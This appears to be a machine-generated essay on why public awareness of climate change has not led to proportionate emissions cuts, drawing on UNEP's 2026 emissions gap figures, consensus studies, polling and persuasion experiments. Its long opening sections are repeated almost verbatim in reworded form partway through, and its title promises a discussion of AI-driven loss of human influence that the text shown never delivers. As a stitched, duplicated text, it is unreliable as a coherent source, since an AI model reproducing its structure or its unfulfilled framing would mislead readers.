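# Climate change: why widespread awareness has not produced proportionate action, and what that implies for AI-driven loss of human influence

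## The warnings, the policy response and the shortfall

Climate change is the rise in the Earth's average temperature that people cause, chiefly by burning coal, oil and gas, together with the resulting changes in rainfall, sea level and extreme weather. The world has warmed by roughly 1.4°C since pre-industrial times, as the Daily Sabah reported in October 2026. Advisers warned a US president about the danger in 1965, and since the 1990s almost every government has belonged to a treaty to limit climate change. Yet emissions in 2025 were about as high as they have ever been. Psychologists, economists and political scientists disagree about why. Their explanations only make sense alongside the record of what scientists told governments and when, what governments did in response, and how far that response falls short. The size of the shortfall depends a good deal on how it is measured.

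Sunlight passes fairly freely through the atmosphere and warms the ground and oceans, which release the energy as infrared radiation. Carbon dioxide absorbs part of that radiation and emits it again in all directions, so heat escapes to space from higher, colder layers of air, which radiate less. The planet then takes in more energy than it gives off, and it warms until the two balance. The comparison to a blanket in UNEP's *The world is likely to exceed a key global warming target soon* (2025) is good enough for most purposes, but it doesn't show that carbon dioxide accumulates. Oceans and plants take up roughly half of what people emit each year. The rest stays in the air, a good part of it for centuries. Warming therefore depends on the running total of emissions, not the yearly rate. Five more years at today's level would add about 200 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide and around 0.1°C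 of peak warming. Holding emissions level would repeat that addition every five years, and the warming would stop only when net carbon dioxide emissions fell to about zero.

### Warnings and treaties, 1965 to 2015

In 1965 the President's Science Advisory Committee gave Lyndon Johnson a report on pollution, *Restoring the Quality of Our Environment*, with an appendix on carbon dioxide by a panel led by the oceanographer Roger Revelle. The panel expected atmospheric carbon dioxide to rise by nearly 25 per cent by 2000 and thought this might measurably change the climate. It proposed research into ways of countering the warming, such as spreading reflective particles over the sea, but did not propose burning less fuel.

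In 1979 the US National Academy of Sciences asked a group under the meteorologist Jule Charney to check what the early climate models implied. The group concluded that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the planet by about 3°C, give or take 1.5°C. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research for governments, gave the same best estimate, with a narrower likely range of 2.5 to 4°C.

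Both documents circulated mainly among officials and scientists. The wider public heard the warning in the hot, dry summer of 1988. That June, James Hansen, director of NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies, told a Senate committee he was 99 per cent confident that the warming was a real trend and not a chance fluctuation. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) and the World Meteorological Organization set up the IPCC the same year. In its first assessment, in 1990, the IPCC expected about 0.3°C of warming per decade if emissions continued unchecked, and calculated that emissions of long-lived gases would have to fall immediately by more than 60 per cent just to hold their concentrations steady. It also acknowledged that it would probably take a decade or more to detect the human effect unequivocally in the temperature record.

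Governments acted on that forecast before they had proof. In 1992, at Rio de Janeiro, they opened the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change for signature. Its stated aim is to prevent dangerous human interference with the climate. It set rich countries a non-binding goal of returning their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding targets for industrialised countries, averaging about 5 per cent below 1990 levels for 2008 to 2012. The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it, and developing countries, including China and India, had no targets.

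At Copenhagen in 2009, governments tried and failed to agree a successor to the Kyoto Protocol that would cover all the large emitters. A handful of leaders produced a short accord that mentioned 2°C and invited countries to write in their own pledges. The Paris Agreement of 2015 made such pledges the basis of the system. Its parties aim to hold warming well below 2°C and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5°C, and each government decides its own contribution. Governments must submit a new pledge every five years, and each is supposed to go further than the last, as The Tribune's *Drastic emission cuts can help return to 1.5°C warming by 2100* explains. There is no penalty for missing a target. Paris covers nearly all countries, rather than the few that Kyoto bound, but its obligations are looser. Even so, the United States has left it twice, most recently in January 2026.

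### How far scientists agree

The IPCC became more certain about human influence on the climate while diplomats negotiated. In 1995 it described that influence as "discernible", in 2007 it called human activity very likely the main cause of recent warming, and in 2021 it called the human influence unequivocal. Other researchers tried to measure scientific agreement by counting papers. *Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming in the scientific literature* (Cook et al., 2013) rated the abstracts of 11,944 papers from 1991 to 2011. About two-thirds took no position on the cause of warming. Of the third that did, 97.1 per cent attributed it to people. Cook's team also asked scientists to rate their own papers, and of those the scientists rated as taking a position, 97.2 per cent attributed warming to people. The economist Richard Tol criticised the sampling and the rating procedure,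 but he did not doubt that the literature overwhelmingly supports human causation.

Lynas, Houlton and Perry (2021), in *Greater than 99% consensus on human caused climate change in the peer-reviewed scientific literature*, repeated the exercise for papers from 2012 onwards. They drew 3,000 at random from a set of 88,125 and found four that were sceptical of human-caused climate change. That puts the consensus at 99.9 per cent if the many papers that take no position are counted, and 99.5 per cent if they are excluded.

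The narrow scope of these studies does matter. They counted papers, not people, and measured agreement only on whether humans cause the warming. Economists and scientists agree much less on how much damage 3°C of warming would do or how fast emissions should fall, and a minister can accept the 99 per cent consensus and still decline to spend money. The abstracts could not show whether people were aware in the fuller sense of knowing that human-caused warming is happening and is dangerous.

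### The shortfall in October 2026

UNEP measures the shortfall each year in its *Emissions Gap Report*. The emissions gap is the difference between the emissions that current pledges or policies would produce and those consistent with an agreed temperature goal. The seventeenth edition came out on 21 October 2026, shortly before the COP31 climate summit in Antalya. Its executive summary, available in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), gives 2025 greenhouse gas emissions as 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, a unit that converts other gases into the quantity of carbon dioxide with the same warming effect.

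UNEP's estimate of 58.4 billion tonnes for 2025 is 0.1 billion tonnes lower than its estimate for 2024, or 0.16 billion by the finer figure in Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026). The uncertainty is 5.5 billion tonnes either way, so the difference doesn't show whether emissions rose or fell. Carbon dioxide from fossil fuels rose by between 0.4 and 1.1 per cent. A fall of about half a billion tonnes from land use offset the rise, partly because fewer forests burned than in 2024. Rogelj (2026), a climate scientist at Imperial College London who contributed to the report, cautioned that land-use emissions are highly uncertain and swing from year to year. The 2025 edition put emissions for 2024 at 57.7 billion tonnes, as Tandon and Keating (2025) reported in *UNEP*, but UNEP has since revised that estimate to about 58.5 billion, so the 2025 figure should be compared with the revised one.

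Emissions grew by 1.7 per cent a year between 1990 and 2015 and by 0.8 per cent a year after that. Compounded, those rates mean that annual emissions are now more than 50 per cent higher than in 1990, when the IPCC published its first assessment. Over the past decade, 63 countries cut their emissions by a total of 1.8 billion tonnes, while 124 others increased theirs by a total of 7.2 billion.

UNEP projects from such trends that warming will reach 2.8°C by 2100, and go on rising, if governments continue with current policies. If they deliver their pledges in full and keep up similar efforts afterwards, it reaches 2.6°C, and if they also meet their net-zero targets, 2.1°C. Warming could exceed any of these figures. *Emissions Gap Report 2026* (Jendrischik, 2026) puts the chance of exceeding 2.8°C under current policies at one in three, and the chance of exceeding 3.4°C at one in ten.

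| UNEP edition | Current policies | Pledges delivered | Pledges and net-zero targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 3.1°C | 2.6–2.8°C | 1.9°C |
| 2025 | 2.8°C | 2.3–2.5°C | 1.9°C |
| 2026 | 2.8°C | 2.6°C | 2.1°C |

Climate policy made modest progress between the 2024 and 2025 editions of UNEP's emissions gap report. Tandon and Keating attribute 0.2°C of the 0.3°C fall in projected warming to new policies and pledges, and the other 0.1°C to changes in method. According to the abstract of *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025), the coming US exit from the Paris Agreement would cancel a further 0.1°C.

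The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. is a big reason for the world losing ground* (2026) reports that UNEP attributed the worse 2026 pledge figure to the US withdrawal and to revised estimates of past emissions. The withdrawal alone would account for the whole rise to 2.6°C if measured from the top of the 2025 range, but only a third of it if measured from the bottom, and the rest would have to come from the revised data and smaller changes. Either way, the new pledges that other countries submitted during the year made a negligible difference.

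Governments did not get better at keeping their pledges either. The gap between pledges and policies shrank in the 2026 edition, but largely because UNEP replaced the US pledge with projections from actual US policies, as the Mail & Guardian explained. Only six members of the G20, the group of large economies, are likely to meet their unconditional 2030 targets under current policies. Rogelj thinks the countries on course tend to have set targets that their emissions were already on track to beat.

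Climate Action Tracker's separate estimates are close to UNEP's. Its *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) projects warming of 2.7°C on current policies, 2.6°C if governments meet their 2030 and 2035 targets, and 2.1°C with long-term pledges. Climate Action Tracker says collective action has stalled for five years, with advances and reversals cancelling each other out.

### Proportionate to what?

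People who argue about whether climate policy is adequate often judge it by different standards without noticing. Proportionate action can mean meeting the goals governments agreed on, doing what a cost-benefit analysis would recommend, or, more loosely, making a real difference compared with doing nothing.

Progress towards the agreed goals has been poor. A good chance of staying below 2°C would require cutting emissions to 24 per cent below their 2025 level by 2035. Limiting the peak to 1.7 to 1.8°C, the lowest still within reach, with an even chance of returning to 1.5°C by 2100, would require a 45 per cent cut. Current pledges would cut emissions by 11 to 15 per cent if every government honoured them. Emissions in 2035 would then be 6 billion tonnes above the 2°C path and 16 billion tonnes above the more ambitious one.

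Even the gap of 16 billion tonnes understates how far governments have fallen short. UNEP's older scenarios for 1.5°C assumed that emissions would start falling around 2020. They did not, and UNEP has now replaced those scenarios with new ones that start from 2025 and allow a higher peak. Under the older scenarios, the gap would have been 25 billion tonnes. It shrank because UNEP changed the scenarios, and Rogelj explicitly warned readers not to mistake this for progress. The new scenarios also depend on removing some 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air this century, which may or may not be possible.

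Cost-benefit estimates of how much warming to accept have varied widely, even within one family of models. The principle is to cut emissions until avoiding one more tonne costs as much as the damage that tonne would do, which economists call the social cost of carbon. William Nordhaus, who shared the Nobel prize in economics for this kind of modelling, published a version in 2018 in which the best policy let warming reach about 3.5°C in 2100. Hänsel and colleagues (2020), in *Climate economics support for the UN climate targets*, updated the climate science and damage estimates in his model, took discount rates from a survey of experts, and arrived at paths broadly in line with the Paris goals. Barrage and Nordhaus (2024), in *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon*, put the optimum below 3°C.

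The 2018 calculation implies that the world is already on course for less warming than would be ideal, while the 2020 calculation implies that it is doing far too little to limit warming. I would not give much weight to the more lenient result, because even Nordhaus's calculation assumes a carbon price on every tonne emitted anywhere, and governments are far from imposing one.

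## The warnings, the policy response and the shortfall

Climate change is the rise in the Earth's average temperature that people cause, mainly by burning coal, oil and gas, and the changes in rainfall, sea level and extreme weather that come with it. The world has warmed by roughly 1.4°C since pre-industrial times, as the Daily Sabah reported in October 2026. Advisers warned a US president about the danger in 1965, and since the 1990s almost every government has belonged to a treaty to limit it. Yet emissions in 2025 were about as high as they have ever been. Psychologists, economists and political scientists disagree about why. To make sense of their explanations, readers need to know what scientists told governments and when, what governments did in response, and how far that response falls short. The size of the shortfall depends a good deal on how it is measured.

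Sunlight passes through the atmosphere fairly freely and warms the ground and the oceans, which emit infrared radiation. Carbon dioxide absorbs part of that radiation and emits it again in all directions, so heat escapes to space from higher, colder layers of air, which radiate less. The planet then takes in more energy than it gives off, and it warms until the two balance. UNEP's *The world is likely to exceed a key global warming target soon* (2025) uses the image of a blanket, which is adequate for most purposes, though this blanket keeps getting thicker. Oceans and plants take up roughly half of the carbon dioxide that people emit each year. The rest stays in the air, a good part of it for centuries, so warming depends on total emissions over time rather than the yearly rate. Five more years at today's level would add about 200 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide and around 0.1°C of peak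 warming. Holding emissions level would repeat that addition every five years, and the warming stops only when net emissions of carbon dioxide fall to about zero.

### Warnings and treaties, 1965 to 2015

In 1965 the President's Science Advisory Committee gave Lyndon Johnson a report on pollution, *Restoring the Quality of Our Environment*, with an appendix on carbon dioxide by a panel led by the oceanographer Roger Revelle. The panel expected atmospheric carbon dioxide to rise by close to 25 per cent by 2000 and thought this might be enough to change the climate measurably. It proposed research into ways of countering the warming, such as spreading reflective particles over the sea, but did not propose burning less fuel.

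In 1979 the US National Academy of Sciences asked a group under the meteorologist Jule Charney to check what the early climate models implied. The group concluded that doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would warm the planet by about 3°C, give or take 1.5°C. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research for governments, also gave 3°C as its best estimate, with a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C.

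Both documents circulated mainly among officials and scientists. The wider public heard the warning in the hot, dry summer of 1988. That June, James Hansen, director of NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies, told a Senate committee he was 99 per cent confident that the warming was not a chance fluctuation. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) and the World Meteorological Organization set up the IPCC the same year. In its first assessment, in 1990, the IPCC expected about 0.3°C of warming per decade if emissions went on unchecked, and calculated that emissions of long-lived gases would have to fall immediately by more than 60 per cent to hold their concentrations steady. It also acknowledged that the human effect probably could not be detected unequivocally in the temperature record for another decade or more.

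Governments acted on that forecast before they had proof. At Rio de Janeiro in 1992, they opened the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change for signature. Its stated aim is to prevent dangerous human interference with the climate, and it set rich countries a non-binding aim of returning their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding targets for industrialised countries, averaging about 5 per cent below 1990 levels for 2008 to 2012. The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it, and developing countries, including China and India, had no targets.

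At Copenhagen in 2009, governments failed to agree on a successor to the Kyoto Protocol that would cover all the large emitters. A handful of leaders instead produced a short accord that mentioned a 2°C limit and invited countries to write in their own pledges. The Paris Agreement of 2015 made such pledges the basis of the system. Its parties aim to hold warming well below 2°C and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5°C, but each government decides what to contribute. According to The Tribune's *Drastic emission cuts can help return to 1.5°C warming by 2100*, governments must submit a new pledge every five years, and each should go further than the one before. Countries face no penalty for missing a target. Paris binds nearly every country, but much more loosely than Kyoto bound a few, and the United States has still left it twice, most recently in January 2026.

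### How far scientists agree

The IPCC's wording grew more certain during the climate negotiations. In 1995 it reported a "discernible" human influence on the climate, in 2007 it called human activity very likely the main cause of recent warming, and in 2021 it called the human influence unequivocal. Other researchers tried to measure agreement by counting papers. *Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming in the scientific literature* (Cook et al., 2013) rated the abstracts of 11,944 papers from 1991 to 2011. About two-thirds took no position on the cause of warming. Of the third that did, 97.1 per cent attributed it to people. Cook and colleagues also asked scientists to rate their own papers, and 97.2 per cent of the papers rated as taking a position attributed warming to people. The economist Richard Tol criticised the sampling and the rating procedure, but he did not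 doubt that the literature overwhelmingly supports human causation.

*Greater than 99% consensus on human caused climate change in the peer-reviewed scientific literature* (Lynas, Houlton and Perry, 2021) repeated the exercise for papers from 2012 onwards. Of 3,000 papers drawn at random from a set of 88,125, four were sceptical. That puts the consensus at 99.9 per cent if the many papers that take no position are counted and 99.5 per cent if they are excluded, a difference that hardly matters.

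A more important limitation is that these studies covered only whether humans cause the warming. They also counted papers rather than people. Economists and scientists agree much less on how much damage 3°C would do or how fast emissions should fall, and a minister can accept the 99 per cent consensus and still decline to spend money. Awareness in the fuller sense includes knowing that human-caused warming is dangerous as well as happening, which the abstracts could not show.

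### The shortfall in October 2026

UNEP's annual *Emissions Gap Report* measures the shortfall as an emissions gap, the difference between the emissions that current pledges or policies imply and those consistent with an agreed temperature goal. The seventeenth edition came out on 21 October 2026, shortly before the COP31 climate summit in Antalya. Its executive summary, available in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), puts greenhouse gas emissions in 2025 at 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, a unit that counts other gases as the amount of carbon dioxide with the same warming effect.

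The total of 58.4 billion tonnes is 0.1 billion lower than in 2024, or 0.16 billion by the more precise figure in Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026). The uncertainty is 5.5 billion tonnes either way, so the difference does not show whether emissions rose or fell. Carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels rose by between 0.4 and 1.1 per cent. Land-use emissions offset that rise by falling about half a billion tonnes, partly because wildfires released less than in 2024. Rogelj (2026), a climate scientist at Imperial College London who contributed to the report, cautioned that land-use emissions are highly uncertain and vary widely from year to year. The 2025 edition put emissions for 2024 at 57.7 billion tonnes, as Tandon and Keating (2025) reported in *UNEP*, but UNEP has since revised that estimate to about 58.5 billion. Comparing the totals published in the two editions would therefore wrongly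 suggest a large increase.

The longer trend is more certain. Emissions grew by 1.7 per cent a year between 1990 and 2015 and by 0.8 per cent a year after that. As a result, annual emissions are now more than 50 per cent higher than in 1990, when the IPCC published its first assessment. Over the past decade, 63 countries cut their emissions by a combined 1.8 billion tonnes, while 124 others increased theirs by 7.2 billion.

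UNEP also projects that warming will reach 2.8°C by 2100, and keep rising, if governments continue with current policies. If they deliver their pledges in full and keep up similar efforts afterwards, it reaches 2.6°C, and if they also meet their net-zero targets, 2.1°C. Warming could exceed any of these figures. *Emissions Gap Report 2026* (Jendrischik, 2026) gives a 66 per cent chance that warming stays below 2.8°C under current policies, so there is a one-in-three chance that it goes higher. There is a one-in-ten chance that it exceeds 3.4°C.

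| UNEP edition | Current policies | Pledges delivered | Pledges and net-zero targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 3.1°C | 2.6–2.8°C | 1.9°C |
| 2025 | 2.8°C | 2.3–2.5°C | 1.9°C |
| 2026 | 2.8°C | 2.6°C | 2.1°C |

The 0.3°C fall in projected warming between the 2024 and 2025 editions reflects only modest progress in climate policy. Tandon and Keating attribute 0.2°C of the fall to new policies and pledges and 0.1°C to changes in method. UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) adds in its abstract that the coming US exit from the Paris Agreement would cancel another 0.1°C.

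UNEP attributed the worse pledge figure of 2026 to the US withdrawal and to revised estimates of past emissions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. is a big reason for the world losing ground* (2026). The withdrawal alone would account for the whole rise to 2.6°C if the rise is measured from the top of the 2025 range. Measured from the bottom, it would account for only a third, with the revised data and smaller changes accounting for the rest. The Tribune reports UNEP as saying that the new pledges countries submitted during the year made a negligible difference.

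Governments also did not get better at keeping their pledges. The gap between pledges and policies shrank in the 2026 edition largely because UNEP replaced the US pledge with projections based on actual US policies, as the Mail & Guardian explained. Only six members of the G20, the group of large economies, are likely to meet their unconditional 2030 targets on current policies. Rogelj thinks the countries on course have typically set targets that allow much higher emissions than they were heading for anyway.

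Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) gives a separate estimate close to UNEP's: 2.7°C on current policies, 2.6°C if governments meet their 2030 and 2035 targets, and 2.1°C with long-term pledges. It describes collective action as having stalled for five years, with advances and reversals cancelling each other out.

### Proportionate to what?

Calling climate action inadequate requires a standard, and people who argue about climate policy often use different ones without noticing. Proportionate action can mean action that meets the goals governments agreed to, action justified by a cost-benefit calculation, or, more loosely, action that makes a real difference compared with doing nothing.

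Governments' pledges fall well short of the goals they have agreed. To have a good chance of staying below 2°C, the world would have to cut emissions by 24 per cent from their 2025 level by 2035. The lowest peak in warming still within reach is 1.7 to 1.8°C, with an even chance of returning to 1.5°C by 2100, and that would require a 45 per cent cut. Current pledges amount to a cut of 11 to 15 per cent if every government honours them. Emissions in 2035 would then be 6 billion tonnes above the 2°C path and 16 billion tonnes above the more ambitious one.

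Even the 16 billion figure understates how far governments have fallen short. UNEP's older scenarios for 1.5°C assumed that emissions would start falling around 2020. Emissions did not fall, and UNEP has replaced those scenarios with new ones that start from 2025 and allow a higher peak. The gap would have been 25 billion tonnes under the old scenarios, and Rogelj explicitly warned readers not to mistake the smaller number for progress. The new scenarios also depend on removing about 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air this century, which may or may not be possible.

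Cost-benefit estimates of how much warming to allow vary widely, even within one family of models. The method is to cut emissions until avoiding one more tonne would cost as much as the damage that tonne would do, which economists call the social cost of carbon. William Nordhaus, who shared the Nobel prize in economics for this kind of work, published a version in 2018 whose best policy let warming reach about 3.5°C in 2100. *Climate economics support for the UN climate targets* (Hänsel et al., 2020) updated the climate science and damage estimates in his model, took discount rates from a survey of experts, and found optimal paths broadly in line with the Paris goals. *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon* (Barrage and Nordhaus, 2024) has since brought the optimum below 3°C. The world is already on course for less warming than the 2018 optimum, but is doing far too little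 by the 2020 calculation. The 2018 result is weak support for current policy, since even Nordhaus's optimum assumes a carbon price on emissions everywhere, and governments have come nowhere near that.

Compared with a world without climate policy, the response looks substantial. Tandon and Keating estimate that warming was heading for just below 4°C under the policies in force when governments adopted the Paris Agreement. It is now heading for 2.8°C. (The pledges of 2015 implied 3 to 3.5°C, and the comparable figure today is 2.6°C, a smaller improvement.) Policy accounts for only part of that fall, because cheaper solar power and revised models also contributed.

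Direct estimates of what policies achieved support the same conclusion. UNEP drew on more than 220 evaluations and found that measures in the electricity sector had cut emissions by an average of 9 per cent compared with what would otherwise have happened, and carbon taxes and emissions trading by 5 to 13 per cent. These results come from particular countries, sectors and periods, as the Hindustan Times notes. *Reduction in greenhouse gas emissions from national climate legislation* (Eskander and Fankhauser, 2020) compared emissions across 133 countries as they passed climate laws. It estimated that the laws were saving 5.9 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year by 2016, or about a tenth of what the world emits today in all greenhouse gases, though this is a statistical estimate and could be wrong by a wide margin.

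The weakness of this yardstick is that nobody can observe a world without policy. In *Emissions – the 'business as usual' story is misleading*, Hausfather and Peters (2020) objected that researchers had too often treated a worst case, with huge growth in coal use and warming near 5°C, as the default future. Almost any record looks good against that baseline. Governments have acted, but anyone who cites the avoided degree as proof that awareness works must also explain the 16-billion-tonne shortfall. The Paris goals are the fairest test of whether knowledge leads to adequate action, because governments chose them knowing the science.

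### From knowing to acting

Campaigners, scientists and officials have long reasoned, often implicitly, that because people know the danger is grave, they will act in proportion to it. This follows only if several other conditions are also met, and a serious failure in any one of them could be enough to prevent proportionate action.

1. People who have heard of climate change understand that it is human-caused and dangerous, and rank it high among their concerns.
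2. They judge the evidence by its accuracy, whether or not the conclusion suits their party or their interests.
3. Those who care know that most other people care too.
4. They give enough weight to harm that falls decades from now to pay for preventing it today.
5. Countries contribute to a common effort even though each would do better by leaving it to the rest.
6. Governments can prevail over the industries that stand to lose most.
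7. Voters who favour action in general still accept it when the cost shows up on a fuel bill.
8. Public pressure, protest included, moves governments towards action and does not set people against it.
9. Concern about the climate is what brings emissions down, where they do come down, and not something else such as the price of a solar panel.

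## What public awareness of climate change consists of

The first condition on that list concerns what people believe about climate change once they have heard of it, and how much it matters to them. Headlines about polls often treat five different things as one: having heard of climate change, accepting that people cause it, worrying about it, ranking it above other problems, and being willing to pay or vote for action. Someone can have heard of climate change but think the sun causes it, or worry about it a good deal but still choose a candidate based on petrol prices.

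The Peoples' Climate Vote, a poll for the UN Development Programme (UNDP), surveyed more than 73,000 people in 77 countries. According to the University of Oxford (2024), 80 per cent wanted their governments to take stronger action on climate change, and 86 per cent wanted countries to set aside their rivalries and work together. Among large emitters, UNDP reports majorities for stronger action ranging from 66 per cent in the United States and Russia to 93 per cent in Italy. But respondents didn't have to give anything up to agree, and the 80 per cent probably includes many people who rarely think about the subject.

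### From hearing about it to paying for it

Not everyone has heard of climate change. Cologna and colleagues (2025) analysed answers from 71,922 people in 68 countries, and their paper, *Extreme weather event attribution predicts climate policy support across the world*, notes that awareness is still relatively low across Africa. Hearing of climate change also doesn't convince everyone that it is happening. In April 2026, 16 per cent of Americans did not know whether global warming was happening, even after the pollsters had defined it for them, according to NCSE (2026), a US science-education group.

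The share of people who accept that humans are causing climate change depends heavily on the question asked. Four American pollsters asked about this between February and April 2026. Pew Research Center found the lowest share (Kennedy and Pula, 2026, *Americans Are Increasingly Pessimistic About Avoiding the Worst Effects of Climate Change*) and Gallup the highest (*Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.*). YouGov (2026) and *Climate Change in the American Mind* (Yale Program on Climate Change Communication and George Mason University Center for Climate Change Communication, 2026) reported shares in between.

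| Pollster | Answers on offer | Share choosing the human cause |
|---|---|---|
| Pew (Kennedy and Pula) | Human activity, natural patterns, no solid evidence of warming, not sure | 48% |
| Yale and George Mason | Human activities or natural changes, assuming that warming is happening | 59% |
| YouGov | Changing because of human activity, changing for other reasons, not changing | 59% |
| Gallup | Pollution from human activities or natural changes | 64% |

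The 16-point spread is twice the range of Pew's figure, which has stayed between 45 and 53 per cent since 2016. Pew lets people say they are unsure, and 17 per cent do. Gallup offers two causes, and only 3 per cent of its respondents did not choose one. Pew's figure of about half is therefore the better estimate of how many Americans hold a settled belief, and it has hardly grown in ten years.

Worry has risen further, though with setbacks. Gallup found 44 per cent of Americans worried "a great deal", close to the highest level since 1989 and well above the 25 per cent of 2011. British concern also dipped around then, from 82 per cent in 2005–06 to 60 per cent in the early 2010s, before recovering to record levels. Hannah Ritchie's *More people care about climate change than you think* (Our World in Data, 2024), which reports the British figures, suggests that the financial crisis may have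 drawn attention away from the climate. The share of Americans who told Gallup that human activity causes warming also reached its low, 50 per cent, in 2010. A recession doesn't change the evidence on what warms the planet, so some people's acceptance of the science was evidently not very firm, although a row over climate scientists' leaked emails in late 2009 may also have shaken it.

Asking people whether they worry more about climate change than they used to is a poor way to measure the trend in worry. In UNDP's poll, 53 per cent said they were more worried than a year earlier and 15 per cent said they were less worried, according to Climate Adaptation Platform's *UNDP Survey Finds Stronger Public Demand for Climate Action*. Gallup covers only one country, but its yearly measure of worry has stayed between 39 and 46 per cent since 2017, which is hard to reconcile with most people growing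 more anxious every year.

More people worry about climate change than rank it high among the country's problems. In Pew's polling, 39 per cent of Americans called it a very big problem for the country. It does not come first even among environmental problems. UPI (2026) reports that 50 per cent of Gallup's respondents worried a great deal about polluted rivers, lakes and reservoirs.

More voters worry about petrol prices than want global warming to be a high priority. In the Yale and George Mason report on politics and policy (2026), 78 per cent of registered voters were worried about the price of petrol and 84 per cent said it was affecting their family's budget, while 49 per cent wanted global warming to be a high or very high priority for the president and Congress. Some voters also support conflicting policies. In the same report, 65 per cent supported moving the economy to 100 per cent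 clean energy by 2050 and 53 per cent supported more offshore drilling for oil and gas, so at least 18 per cent supported both.

Support for climate policies drops sharply when the question includes a cost. Cologna and colleagues asked about five policies. They found that 82 per cent of people strongly supported protecting forests and land, and 75 per cent strongly supported more sustainable energy. Only 29 per cent strongly supported higher taxes on fossil fuels, and 22 per cent supported taxes on carbon-intensive foods such as beef as strongly. Forests and wind farms cost money too, but the question didn't include that cost. When researchers asked people in 125 countries whether they would pay 1 per cent of their income, 69 per cent worldwide said they would, but only 48 per cent did in Britain and the United States. Even these figures may overstate how many would actually pay.

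Voting preferences follow a similar pattern. The Yale and George Mason survey found that 58 per cent of American voters prefer a candidate who supports action on global warming. But only 31 per cent would insist on a congressional candidate who favours more renewable energy, and 59 per cent said the issue would not decide their vote. One in ten had contacted an official about global warming in the past year, and two per cent were taking part in a campaign.

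### What more information changes

If people hold back because they know too little, telling them more should increase their support for action. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment on this with 10,527 people. About a third read that 97 per cent of climate scientists agree that human-caused climate change is happening. Another third read this and also that 88 per cent agree climate change is a crisis. The rest read an unrelated message. Beforehand, participants underestimated the 97 per cent figure by about 12 percentage points on average.

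The researchers measured effects in Cohen's *d*, which is the difference between two groups' average answers divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of the answers). By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 is a medium one.

| Outcome of the 97 per cent message | Effect (*d*) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived scientific consensus | 0.47 | 0.41 to 0.52 |
| Belief that people cause climate change | 0.10 | 0.04 to 0.15 |
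| Belief that climate change is real | 0.06 | 0.01 to 0.12 |
| Worry | 0.05 | −0.01 to 0.10 |
| Support for public action | 0.02 | −0.03 to 0.08 |

People learned the fact, but learning it did very little to make them want a policy. Adding the word "crisis" did not change their worry or their support for action. The study used convenience samples rather than representative ones, and 68 per cent of participants had a degree. The message corrected misperceptions more in people who had not heard it before, so a less educated public might learn more from it. The much larger gap between learning the fact and wanting a policy would still remain.

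Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, tested eleven interventions, chosen from experts' proposals, on 59,440 people in 63 countries, against a control group that read a literary passage. Some interventions made climate change feel closer in time and place, some evoked fear or anger, and one had people write a letter to a member of a future generation. Afterwards, participants rated their beliefs and their support for nine policies from 0 to 100, and said whether they would share a climate fact on social media.

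Participants could also work to help the climate. On each of up to eight web pages, they searched for numbers with an even first digit and an odd second digit, and the researchers paid for one real tree per completed page. The task was deliberately tedious so that helping took effort.

The best intervention for belief raised it by 2.3 points, and the best for policy support, the letter, raised that by 2.6. Provoking negative emotions increased willingness to share the fact by 12.1 percentage points. No intervention increased tree planting, and four reduced it, including the letter and the one that raised belief most. The researchers suspect that the longer interventions used up people's patience. After adjusting for time, they found that five interventions did increase planting, but they had not planned that analysis in advance, so the finding is only tentative. Average belief was already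 about 86 out of 100, which left little room to raise it, but this doesn't explain the failure to increase tree planting.

Information about climate policies seems to raise support for them more than information about the dangers of climate change does. The OECD surveyed 40,000 people in 20 countries and showed some of them a video on the effects of climate change, some a video on how particular policies work, and some both. According to Our World in Data, the video on climate impacts raised support for policies least, the policy video raised it much more, and the two together raised it most. People's support depended on whether they thought a policy would cut emissions, whether they would lose by it, and whether it would hit the poor hardest, none of which they could learn by studying atmospheric physics.

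Other psychologists are more hopeful about persuasion. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* reports another tournament, in which some strategies motivated people, but feedback on their personal carbon footprints, which environmental agencies favour, did not. All these experiments tested brief encounters, so they are weak evidence about the effects of twenty years of news coverage. Opinion can change considerably over longer periods. The share of Britons who thought they were already feeling the effects of climate change rose from 41 per cent in 2010 to 73 per cent in 2019.

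### What extreme weather changes

Experiencing floods and heatwaves might persuade people who are not persuaded by reading about climate change. Howe, Marlon and colleagues (2019), in *How will climate change shape climate opinion?*, reviewed 73 papers on the subject and found that the results depend on how researchers measure experience. Of 32 papers that relied on people's own reports of unusual weather, 27 found a link between those reports and stronger climate opinions. But people who already worry about the climate are quicker to notice strange weather, or to remember it as strange, so their opinions may influence their reports rather than the other way around.

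Papers that used weather records instead found weaker and less consistent effects. The largest used nearly 350,000 American survey responses from 1999 to 2017 and found slightly more worry where average temperatures were higher. Hot spells sometimes raised concern, but it faded as the heat passed. The few studies that tracked changes in opinion over several years found little or no effect.

Cologna and colleagues extended the question to countries that earlier researchers had mostly ignored. They compared the estimated share of each country's population exposed to each of seven kinds of extreme weather in an average year with support for the five climate policies. They found no relationship for five of the seven. Support was higher in countries with more exposure to wildfires and lower in those with more exposure to heavy rain, but both patterns disappeared when they controlled for land area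 and existing climate beliefs.

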